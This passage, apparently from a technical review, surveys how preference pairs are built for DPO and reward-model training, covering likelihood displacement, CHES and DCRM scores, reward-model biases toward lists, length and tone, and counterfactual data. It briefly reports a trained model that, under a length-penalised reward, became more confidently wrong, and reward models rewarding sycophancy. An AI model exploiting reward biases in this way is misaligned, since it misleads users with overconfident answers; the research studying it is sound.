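These results come from one model released in 2024. Later work mostly tests parts of the argument instead of repeating the comparison. Huang and Goyal confirmed that always preferring the stronger model's answer can be harmful. They labelled the same pairs of answers, from Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B, in two ways that disagreed on only some pairs. When a reward model chose the better answer in each pair, DPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's answer was always chosen, the win rate fell to 10.3%. Gemma's answers also contained more emojis, and so did the trained model's. For Llama-2-7B, the difference was much smaller, at 14.1% against 13.3%.

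Developers nonetheless use such pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *EngGPT2* (2026) both describe training data that pairs answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Two models from the same family probably write more alike than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama do, so their answers would have fewer irrelevant differences. EngGPT2's developers trained on these pairs with APO, so the anchored loss is also used without the revisions it was introduced with.

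Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer a different explanation for results like CLAIR's. In their experiments, better chosen answers improved the model a lot, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. CLAIR's chosen answers contain GPT-4 Turbo's corrections, so they should be better than the model's own. But the quality of the chosen answers doesn't explain why GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers, which are presumably at least as good, did so badly under DPO. Part of Pan and colleagues' theory also assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent, which a revision and its original are not.

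Pairs made by revision can also be mislabeled. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes pairs made by correcting an answer's weaknesses or degrading its strengths, and others made by sampling several answers. The chosen answer was the right one in 83% of the purely synthetic pairs, compared with 92% of the pairs that included real user feedback.

For models that carry out tasks in many steps, a minimal pair can be found without rewriting anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends finding two attempts at a task that reached the same web page and then took different actions, where an automatic checker passed one attempt and failed the other. If the goal was to set a priority field to "High", for example, the rejected action would be setting it to "Low". Both actions have the same prompt, which contains the goal and the state of the page. Comparing the whole attempts would instead lower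 the probability of every step in the failed one, including the correct steps.

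## How similar the chosen and rejected answers should be

When one answer is a revision of the other, the model has few irrelevant differences to learn from. But DPO learns only from differences, and when the two answers are nearly the same, training on the remaining difference may change the model in ways nobody intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". This is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely during training. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

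### How "Yes" can gain from a pair it isn't in

Suppose each answer is a single token. The model condenses the prompt into a hidden state $h$, which is its last-layer activation, and has an output vector $W_z$ for every token $z$. The logit of $z$ is the dot product $W_z\cdot h$, so

$$\log p(z)=W_z\cdot h-\log\sum_{z'}\exp(W_{z'}\cdot h)$$

The sum is the same for every token. It cancels when one subtracts the log-probability of the rejected token $r$ from that of the chosen token $c$:

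$$\log p(c)-\log p(r)=(W_c-W_r)\cdot h$$

The gradient of this gap with respect to $h$ is therefore $W_c-W_r$. Training moves $h$ in that direction, and a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of each token $z$ by

$$\eta\,W_z\cdot(W_c-W_r)$$

Anything that $W_c$ and $W_r$ have in common cancels in their difference. "No" and "Never" both express negation, so the difference between their vectors may contain little of it or even point away from it. A token outside the pair can then gain more than the chosen token.

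Some made-up vectors show how. Let the first coordinate stand for negation and the second for how usual the word is as a reply to a yes-or-no question. "Never" is more emphatic than "No", so the difference is (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2). If these are the only three tokens and $h$ starts at (0.5, 2), one step of size 1 has the following effects:

| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
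|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Never | (3, −1) | −5 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The gap between the log-probabilities of "No" and "Never" has grown from 3.5 to 8.5, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" is now by far the most likely answer.

This gets worse when the two output vectors are closer together. To widen the gap by $G$, $h$ has to move a distance of $G/\|W_c-W_r\|$, so if the vectors are half as far apart, $h$ must move twice as far. The larger move can change the logits of other tokens more.

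The calculation also applies to the first differing word in a longer pair. In the two assessments of Emily, the model predicts "technically" and "supportive" from the same hidden state, because everything before them is identical.

Real training also changes the output vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that when training uses one pair of one-token answers and changes only those vectors, the chosen token can't lose probability. The displacement comes from changes to the hidden state.

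For answers of any length, let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r$$

This expression is negative only if the two gradients point in similar directions and $g_r$ is longer, so similarity alone is not enough. If the answers are identical, the expression is zero and the pair has no effect. A chosen answer that the model already expects is easier to displace because its gradient tends to be small.

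The expression can have either sign, which helps explain a result that seems to contradict Razin and colleagues. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one step on a single pair raised the chosen answer's probability and lowered the rejected one's. When they trained on many pairs, many of the chosen answers became less probable. They attribute this to updates for one pair also affecting similar answers in other pairs. Razin and colleagues agree that more pairs can make displacement worse, but their experiments show that a single pair can be enough to cause it.

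### One prompt, one word

In those experiments, each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned three models to give one-word answers, then trained them with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words and averaged the results:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
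|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No"; "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

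The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. The probabilities show the largest fall between any two training steps, so they may overstate how far the chosen token's probability had fallen by the end of training.

Chosen tokens lost an average of 0.62 in probability when paired with their opposites and 0.55 when paired with near-synonyms. Similarity in meaning had more effect on where the probability went than on how much was lost. With opposites, it went to other ways of writing the same word, which is harmless, but with near-synonyms, some of it went to words with a different meaning.

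### Training a model to refuse

The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and had a second model label each as a refusal or not. They chose refusals over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only aim of the training, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the fall.

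The model wrote the two answers in each pair separately, so these were not minimal pairs. Both answers did the same thing, and often both were refusals, so the label recorded only which refusal a reward model scored higher. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as with the full dataset.

### Measuring similarity in the model's activations

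To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a score from their theory, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $S_c$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $S_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=S_c\cdot S_r-\|S_c\|^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Its formula is the condition on gradients with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. In the theory, each product of two hidden states has its own coefficient. CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one, because over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets tested.

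Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They ranked the pairs by score, took 512 from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Training raised the log-probability of the chosen answers in the lowest-scoring groups and lowered it in the others, with larger drops in groups with higher scores.

They ran the same test with edit distance and found that it did not predict displacement. The chosen answers became more probable in nearly all the groups, and the few decreases were small. They report that Pal and colleagues had instead suggested in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance relative to their length.

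One reason is that edit distance compares words, while training acts on the model's internal representations. "No" and "Never" have no word in common, and two refusals can share few words yet have similar hidden states. Edit distance also stays the same when the chosen and rejected answers are swapped, while CHES changes. Displacement should change too, because it depends on which answer's gradient is longer.

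That asymmetry makes CHES sensitive to length. Suppose every hidden state were the same unit vector. A chosen answer of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 would score 200 − 100 = 100. If the chosen answer had 20 tokens and the rejected one 10, the score would be 200 − 400 = −200. Real hidden states are not identical, but the effect is similar, because over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of chosen and rejected answers were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. The highest-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer. Some of CHES's success on UltraFeedback may therefore come from length, which was not one of the measures compared with it.

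For filtering, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that averages the hidden states instead of summing them. They kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

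Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. The labels alone would identify those pairs, so a simpler filter might have done nearly as well. Keeping the pairs with the lowest scores would also be a poor way to select minimal pairs. If two answers differ in one word, their average hidden states are almost the same and the score is close to zero, which is high for this version. The filter would probably discard most such pairs, even if the word was important.

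### The case for close pairs

The best evidence in favour of close pairs comes from experiments that also consider how much better the chosen answer is. Huang and Goyal combined the two in a score they call the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

The score is meant to measure what share of the total difference between the two answers is worth learning. Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's reward-model score minus the rejected answer's. The token edit distance is $e_\Delta$, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities the reference model gives them. For small margins, the numerator is about a quarter of $r_\Delta$, so halving both the margin and the distance leaves the score roughly unchanged.

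Across many training sets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. Each component alone had a somewhat weaker correlation, at −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability difference and 0.43 for the reward margin.

Huang and Goyal then used the score to choose pairs from five Llama-3.2-1B answers to each prompt. The usual method pairs the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead reduced the average edit distance from 434 tokens to 356 and the average reward margin by about 15%. The win rate after training rose from 22.8% to 24.8%, so pairs with a smaller difference in quality gave slightly better results when the answers were also more similar. With Llama-2-7B's own answers, the win rate was 22.4% for both methods.

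Closeness was much less useful without a difference in quality. Choosing the closest pairs and ignoring the reward margin gave Llama-2-7B a win rate of only 14.8%, against 12.6% before training. Leaving out edit distance and keeping the other two components gave 24.0%, higher than with the full score, but results on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, got worse. The evidence for close wording in particular is therefore rather weak.

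It also doesn't extend to minimal pairs. Answers that are 356 tokens apart are close only compared with other sampled answers, whereas Wadhawan and colleagues' planted errors changed about six words. Because DCRM is a ratio, a pair with a very small distance can score well even if its reward margin is tiny and probably reflects noise in the reward model.

### How much better the chosen answer should be

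In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the reward margin directly. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from the model they were training, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one closest to the mean, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven answers give 21 possible pairs. They trained each of four models on each kind of pair.

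A small margin between the chosen and rejected answers gave worse results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 34.63% when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above it. The win rate rose to 48.18% when the rejected answer was instead two standard deviations below the mean.

However, the largest margin was not the best. Pairing the best answer with the worst produced the lowest training loss but a win rate about 3 points lower. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may also be bad in some obvious way, such as being garbled, which the model could learn to avoid without learning much about quality. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the chosen answer from as many samples as possible but the rejected one from only five.

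Pan and colleagues found that the margin between the chosen and rejected answers mattered much less than the quality of the chosen answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs from UltraFeedback. Better chosen answers raised the length-corrected win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the margin was roughly constant, while a wider margin added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

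They also explain why the rejected answer might matter so little. Suppose the model being trained writes new rejected answers at each step. The average gradient of the log-probability of a model's own samples is zero, because its probabilities always sum to one. When $\beta$ is small, the rejected answers therefore nearly cancel out, and DPO comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In their test on UltraFeedback, the two methods had win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%.

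The theory again doesn't cover revisions, and the cancellation also requires the rejected answers to come from the current model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues generated their Llama answers with the model before training, which may be why DPO did so much worse than fine-tuning when they paired those answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Which results conflict

A chosen and a rejected answer can be similar in wording, in the activations they produce in the model, or in quality. These can vary separately, but people who disagree about similar pairs often mix them up. For example, "No" and "Never" are different words but may produce similar activations. Changing "four planes" to "six planes" can make a correct answer wrong while leaving nearly all the wording, and probably most of the activations, the same.

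Razin and colleagues don't contradict Huang and Goyal once these are kept apart. Edit distance can be a poor predictor of displacement even if closer wording helps a model learn which answers the reward model scores higher. Razin and colleagues also tracked the chosen answer's probability and refusals, while Huang and Goyal measured win rates on general instructions. A model can improve on AlpacaEval while its chosen answers become less probable, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in that setting. Xiao and colleagues found that none of their 21 kinds of pair made a model worse on AlpacaEval than before training, but that test was unlikely to detect a fall in refusals.

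The CLAIR experiment is compatible with both. Its revised pairs did much better with APO-zero than with plain DPO on the main test, as one would expect if close pairs carry a useful signal but can cause displacement when trained on with DPO.

The conflict over quality is more serious. Both Xiao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues held the chosen answer fixed and changed the rejected one, yet the margin made a difference of 13.6 points for Xiao and colleagues and at most 1.4 for Pan and colleagues. Their margins aren't directly comparable because they used different reward models. Pan and colleagues' answers also came from several models and probably differed in many ways even when their scores were close, while Xiao and colleagues' answers all came from one model. When Xiao and colleagues paired the best answer with one that scored two standard deviations above the mean, the training loss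 hardly fell, apparently because the model couldn't tell the two apart.

So the margin may matter a lot until the model can tell the answers apart, and little after that. When the margin is small, the reward model is also more likely to have labelled the wrong answer as chosen. Neither study measured activations, so the similarity of the answers' activations could explain part of Xiao and colleagues' result. Varying one of the three quantities while holding the other two constant would help settle this.

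### Using close pairs without displacement

Some remedies keep the close pairs and change the training. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected answer's score in the DPO loss by a number slightly below 1, which weakens the push against that answer. They show that this raises the chosen answer's probability, compared with plain DPO, whenever the gradients of the two log-probabilities point in similar directions. That was true of 71.4% of the pairs they checked in UltraFeedback. The change usually also shrinks the gap between the two answers, so they advise keeping the multiplier close to 1.

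Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen answer adds only "the protagonist" and an article to a sentence about someone getting a coke. In the other, both answers are "Female." The second pair wastes data but can't cause displacement, because identical answers cancel exactly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, train on close pairs without using the gradient of a preference loss. They first use DPO to train on pairs whose two answers differ in log-probability by more than 3 under the reference model. For the remaining close pairs, they try more than a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer, check whether each change makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable on average, and combine the results into one update.

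This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate from 32.6% with DPO on all pairs to 35.8%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 24.1% to 26.2%. But Mistral's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Changing only the output layer may explain some of the protection against displacement, since Razin and colleagues proved that training the output vectors alone can't lower the probability of a one-token chosen answer.

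Leaving out the close pairs made little difference, with win rates of 32.9% for Llama and 23.9% for Mistral. This suggests that a small difference in log-probability is a poor sign of a harmful pair. Two unrelated answers can be equally probable, and "No" can be far more probable than the similar answer "Never". Huang and Goyal even treat a small difference as an advantage.

Log-probabilities and activations also depend on the model, so a pair that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well the gradient from each pair matched the average gradient from separate validation pairs. They found that the same pair could help one model and harm another. Pairs with a moderate match helped most. Poorly matched pairs made the model worse at telling chosen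 from rejected answers in new pairs, and the best-matched pairs led to overfitting. An approximation of this measure that needs less compute selected 50% to 64% of the data and raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it. This selection has to be repeated for each model, whereas edit distance can be computed once per dataset.

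## Testing and training reward models with one changed attribute

Several experiments in the last two sections used a reward model to decide which answer was better, so any bias in its scores affected the labels. A reward model learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, usually by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

where $R(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. As with DPO, anything that tells the chosen answers from the rejected ones reduces this loss, including length, formatting and tone.

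In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could use only this feature would fit that figure by giving lists a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. But when two answers are otherwise equally good, any bonus makes the list win every time, so a weak tendency in the data can become a strong one in the model's choices.

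Comparing the average score of long answers with that of short ones doesn't isolate the effect of length, because naturally long answers differ from short ones in other ways too. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each relevant fact and nothing for length. If long answers contain two more facts on average, they will score two points higher, and this will look like an effect of length. More data won't help, and correcting for the number of facts still leaves every other difference that nobody measured.

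### Rewriting an answer twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, starts from a single answer and has a language model change one attribute. RATE offsets the rewriter's accidental changes, such as corrected typos, in three steps:

1. Rewrite the answer to reverse the attribute, for example from long to short.
2. Rewrite the result to change the attribute back, from short to long.
3. Subtract the score of the short rewrite from that of the long one, ignoring the original.

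The rewriter has processed both remaining texts, so it should have corrected the typos in each. The order is reversed for an answer that was originally short. The estimate is the average difference over all answers.

To see when this works, let $a(1)$ and $a(0)$ be the parts of the score that depend on the attribute and on anything the rewriter leaves alone. Let $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the parts that depend on accidental changes, for the original, the first rewrite and the second. If the original has the attribute, comparing it with the first rewrite gives

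$$a(1)-a(0)+(e_0-e_1)$$

while comparing the two rewrites gives

$$a(1)-a(0)+(e_2-e_1)$$

The last bracket averages to zero if accidental changes have the same distribution in both directions. The method also assumes that the score is the sum of the two parts, so that a typo lowers the score by as much in a long answer as in a short one.

Three examples from Reber and colleagues' data show the correction succeeding and failing. The scores in the first row come from a different reward model than those in the other two.

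| Attribute | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Longer | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| More positive | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.070 |

The first text is a film review full of typos, which begins "It wsa great to see". Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed the typos, so using a single rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points. The second is a list of advantages of "ssd's", which both rewrites corrected to "SSDs". Comparing the two rewrites removes three quarters of the apparent benefit of length.

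In the third example, the original text lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do. The rewriter made this negative by changing it to "unable to", which is presumably false, and the second rewrite made it positive again. The accidental change in truth accompanies the change in sentiment in both rewrites, so it doesn't cancel out. The estimated effect of sentiment may therefore include a penalty for a false statement.

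Reber and colleagues tested RATE where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should itself have almost no effect on the score, but as they added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for it, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and made the positive reviews in the sample increasingly likely to be long. The simple comparison showed a growing effect of length, and RATE again showed almost none.

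On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of the models had been trained to remove several of another model's biases, including a bias towards length. The RATE estimates suggest that this training reduced these biases less than the simple comparison implied, and that the new model may penalise complexity.

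### When an effect is a fault

RATE measures how much an attribute changes the score, but not whether it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used double rewrites to make pairs for five attributes and had people judge 100 pairs for each. List formatting had the largest effect: the reward models they tested preferred the answer with more of it 89.5% of the time, while they preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time. But people mostly liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. The models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

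Some of these pairs differ in more than the named attribute. In the example for length, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health" becomes a long sentence that specifies 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and says that people "may" benefit. A reward model could score the longer sentence higher for its detail or lower for its hedging.

### From penalties to ties

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edited answers for training. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias, such as vagueness, added the bias to the rejected answer, and kept the labels. Training on these pairs reduced the model's average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because disagreement fell for jargon and vagueness. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Because the edited answer is always the rejected one, these pairs teach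 the model to penalise the attribute, even if the model did not favour it too much before.

A *tied pair*, two answers that should receive the same score, can be used to teach a model to ignore an attribute. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made such pairs by paraphrasing and penalized the model for any difference in score. They tested the model on 28 kinds of rewriting that should not change which answer is better, such as adding typos or renaming variables in code. One of these exposed a flaw in RewardBench, a standard test that asks reward models to pick the better of two answers. In its mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

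On ordinary chat questions, the rewriting lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 15.3 points and that of the model trained on paraphrases by 7.9 points. Training on paraphrases also helped with kinds of rewriting that it had not included. But the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on the original questions. On safety questions, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 73.1%, while the standard model's fell from 84.6% to 75.3%, so it lost less accuracy but still scored lower after the rewriting.

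### Teaching what matters as well as what doesn't

A reward model that gives every answer the same score satisfies every pair labeled a tie. Crome (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*) therefore combines ties with pairs whose quality differs. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists five qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and completeness, and then edits existing answers one quality at a time. It makes rejected answers better and chosen answers worse. Each edited answer is paired with its original, and the better of the two is labeled as chosen.

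These edits also change features that shouldn't matter. For example, removing the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat from an answer about the causes of global warming makes the answer less complete, but also shorter. A model trained on the pair could learn to reward either completeness or length. Asking for a minimal edit doesn't help, because removing the explanation still shortens the answer.

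Crome's remedy is to attach the same two answers to an unrelated question, say how to boil an egg, and label them a tie. Neither answer is any use now, so the difference in completeness no longer matters, but the difference in length remains. Crome does the same with pairs from the original data. Nobody has to list the spurious features or write new text. If the scores of two tied answers differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

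$$-\tfrac12\bigl[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\bigr]$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when $\Delta=0$ and rises to 1.13 when $\Delta=2$.

There is a gap in this argument. Suppose the model's score is

$$\rho\,(a\,q+b\,\ell)$$

where $\rho$ is 1 for an answer on the right topic and 0 otherwise, $q$ is quality, $\ell$ is length, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. Every answer to an unrelated question then scores zero, so the ties hold for any value of $b$. The model can go on rewarding length in relevant answers, which are the ones that matter. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson in much the same way: bullet points should earn a reward only if the content is relevant.

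They also tried ties that keep the original question. A language model rewrote each rejected answer to match the chosen one in quality without changing its style, but they found that the match wasn't perfect.

### What Crome gained

The main experiments started from about 60,000 preference pairs. The table compares versions of one reward model, based on Gemma-2-9B, that reads two answers together and picks the better one. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. The last column shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset used for training.

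| Training data | RewardBench | reWordBench | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 60.0% | 74.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Crome, edits by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Crome, edits by Gemma-3-27B | 85.2% | 67.9% | not reported |

Crome did slightly worse on the held-out pairs and much better on the other tests. One would expect this if the other models relied on spurious features, which still predict the right answer in data from the same source. Most of the improvement over RRM on RewardBench came from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). On the harder chat questions, the difference was only 1.3 points. When the models scored each answer separately, Crome did 3.3 points worse than RRM on those questions.

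Every version with ties did better than training on the quality edits alone. The unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench, while the ties that kept the original question did best on reWordBench. That fits the gap described above, since reWordBench mostly changes the style of answers that are still on topic. However, the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

As Srivastava and colleagues point out, the last row of the table shows that the method still works with a weaker editor, but its advantage over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from Gemini's judgement of what makes an answer better.

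### What the editing model decides

RATE and Crome both rely on imperfect edits, but errors affect them differently. RATE estimates an average, so mistakes in individual rewrites do little harm if they occur equally in both directions. Crome gives each edited pair a fixed label, so a failed edit trains the reward model on a wrong label. Crome has some protection against systematic error, because Gemini wrote the better answer in one kind of quality edit and the worse answer in the other. Traces of Gemini's style should roughly cancel if the final data contain equal numbers of both kinds.

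Crome then filters the added pairs, keeping a pair only if a baseline reward model's prediction contradicts its label or has low confidence. This removes easy examples, but it also raises the share of pairs with wrong labels, since a competent baseline's predictions should contradict those labels. Automatic checks catch some of these pairs.

Crome also uses Gemini to list the qualities that should affect the score. When a prompt asked for two causes of global warming in a table, the list included format and conciseness, although Srivastava and colleagues give formatting and length as examples of spurious features. Format does matter when someone asks for a table. But if Gemini mistakenly listed it for another question, Crome would train the reward model to give higher scores for it, and if Gemini left out a quality that matters, no edit would train the reward model on that quality. Such mistakes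 are harder to notice when the same model lists the qualities and writes the edits.

Crome's theoretical analysis doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a relevant quality leaves every spurious feature unchanged. Under those assumptions, the quality edits would not introduce the problem that the ties are meant to solve.

### Newer reward models

Efforts to remove the bias towards length have sometimes reversed it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect solution first with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of the correct one. An older model chose the correct solution more often when it was wordier. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove this preference, chose it less often. All five also penalised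 uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Paraphrases can reverse a reward model's choice. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of two answers that most affected their scores until the reward model preferred the worse answer. This search shows that such paraphrases exist, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would reverse the choice. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, length and tone, and measures how much its score lead over the rejected answer changes. It rewrites each answer only once and ignores the direction of the change, so score changes caused by the rewriter's accidental corrections count as sensitivity to style and can't average out.

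Reward models should also take style into account when a prompt calls for it. *RMGAP* (2026) gives reward models four answers in different styles and a prompt that calls for one of them, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers. Each prompt comes in three equivalent wordings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, averaged 70%. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which tests language models that grade answers, likewise combines changes of format, wording and length with rewrites that should reverse the grade.

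All these tests score existing answers, whereas a model in training writes new ones to suit the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest level shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this substitution of one bias for another, even if the test uses the true quality of every answer. To detect it, researchers have to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward and then measure the other attributes.

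## Edits that change the correct label

Crome's quality edits resemble counterfactually augmented data, an older use of label-changing pairs in text classification. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used such data to make models ignore spurious features that nobody had listed.

Suppose the company that gave men more than their share of interviews adds a copy of each past application, keeping the name but changing the qualifications so that the opposite label is correct. Each man's name then appears equally often with both labels, so a man's name no longer predicts an interview. Group-term swapping has the same effect, but someone must first suspect that names are the problem.

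### How people made the edits

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 film reviews while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers edited each review, and they often changed different words. The Jaccard overlap between the places they edited averaged 25.5%.

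The second task was natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise puts some students in a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" is an entailment. A worker made it a contradiction by changing the premise to put the students on a soccer field. Workers rewrote each hypothesis once for each of the two other labels, then did the same with each premise, so every original pair produced four edited ones.

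The originals came from SNLI, a large inference dataset. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on several mixtures and measured its accuracy:

| Training data | Ordinary pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

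With the same amount of data, including edited pairs lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on ordinary pairs but raised it by 20 points on pairs with edited premises and by 3.5 points on pairs with edited hypotheses.

The large gain on edited premises reflects a known flaw in SNLI. The people who wrote its hypotheses left clues to the label, such as negation words, so a model can often guess the label without the premise. A small neural network that received only the hypotheses reached 69% accuracy after training on 500,000 originals, 60% after training on 8,300 originals, and 44% after training on a combined 8,300 originals and edits. Always guessing the most common label would give about 35%. The edits account for about 16 points of the 25-point drop, and the smaller dataset accounts for the rest. The edits work because changing the premise puts the same hypothesis in the data under all three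 labels.

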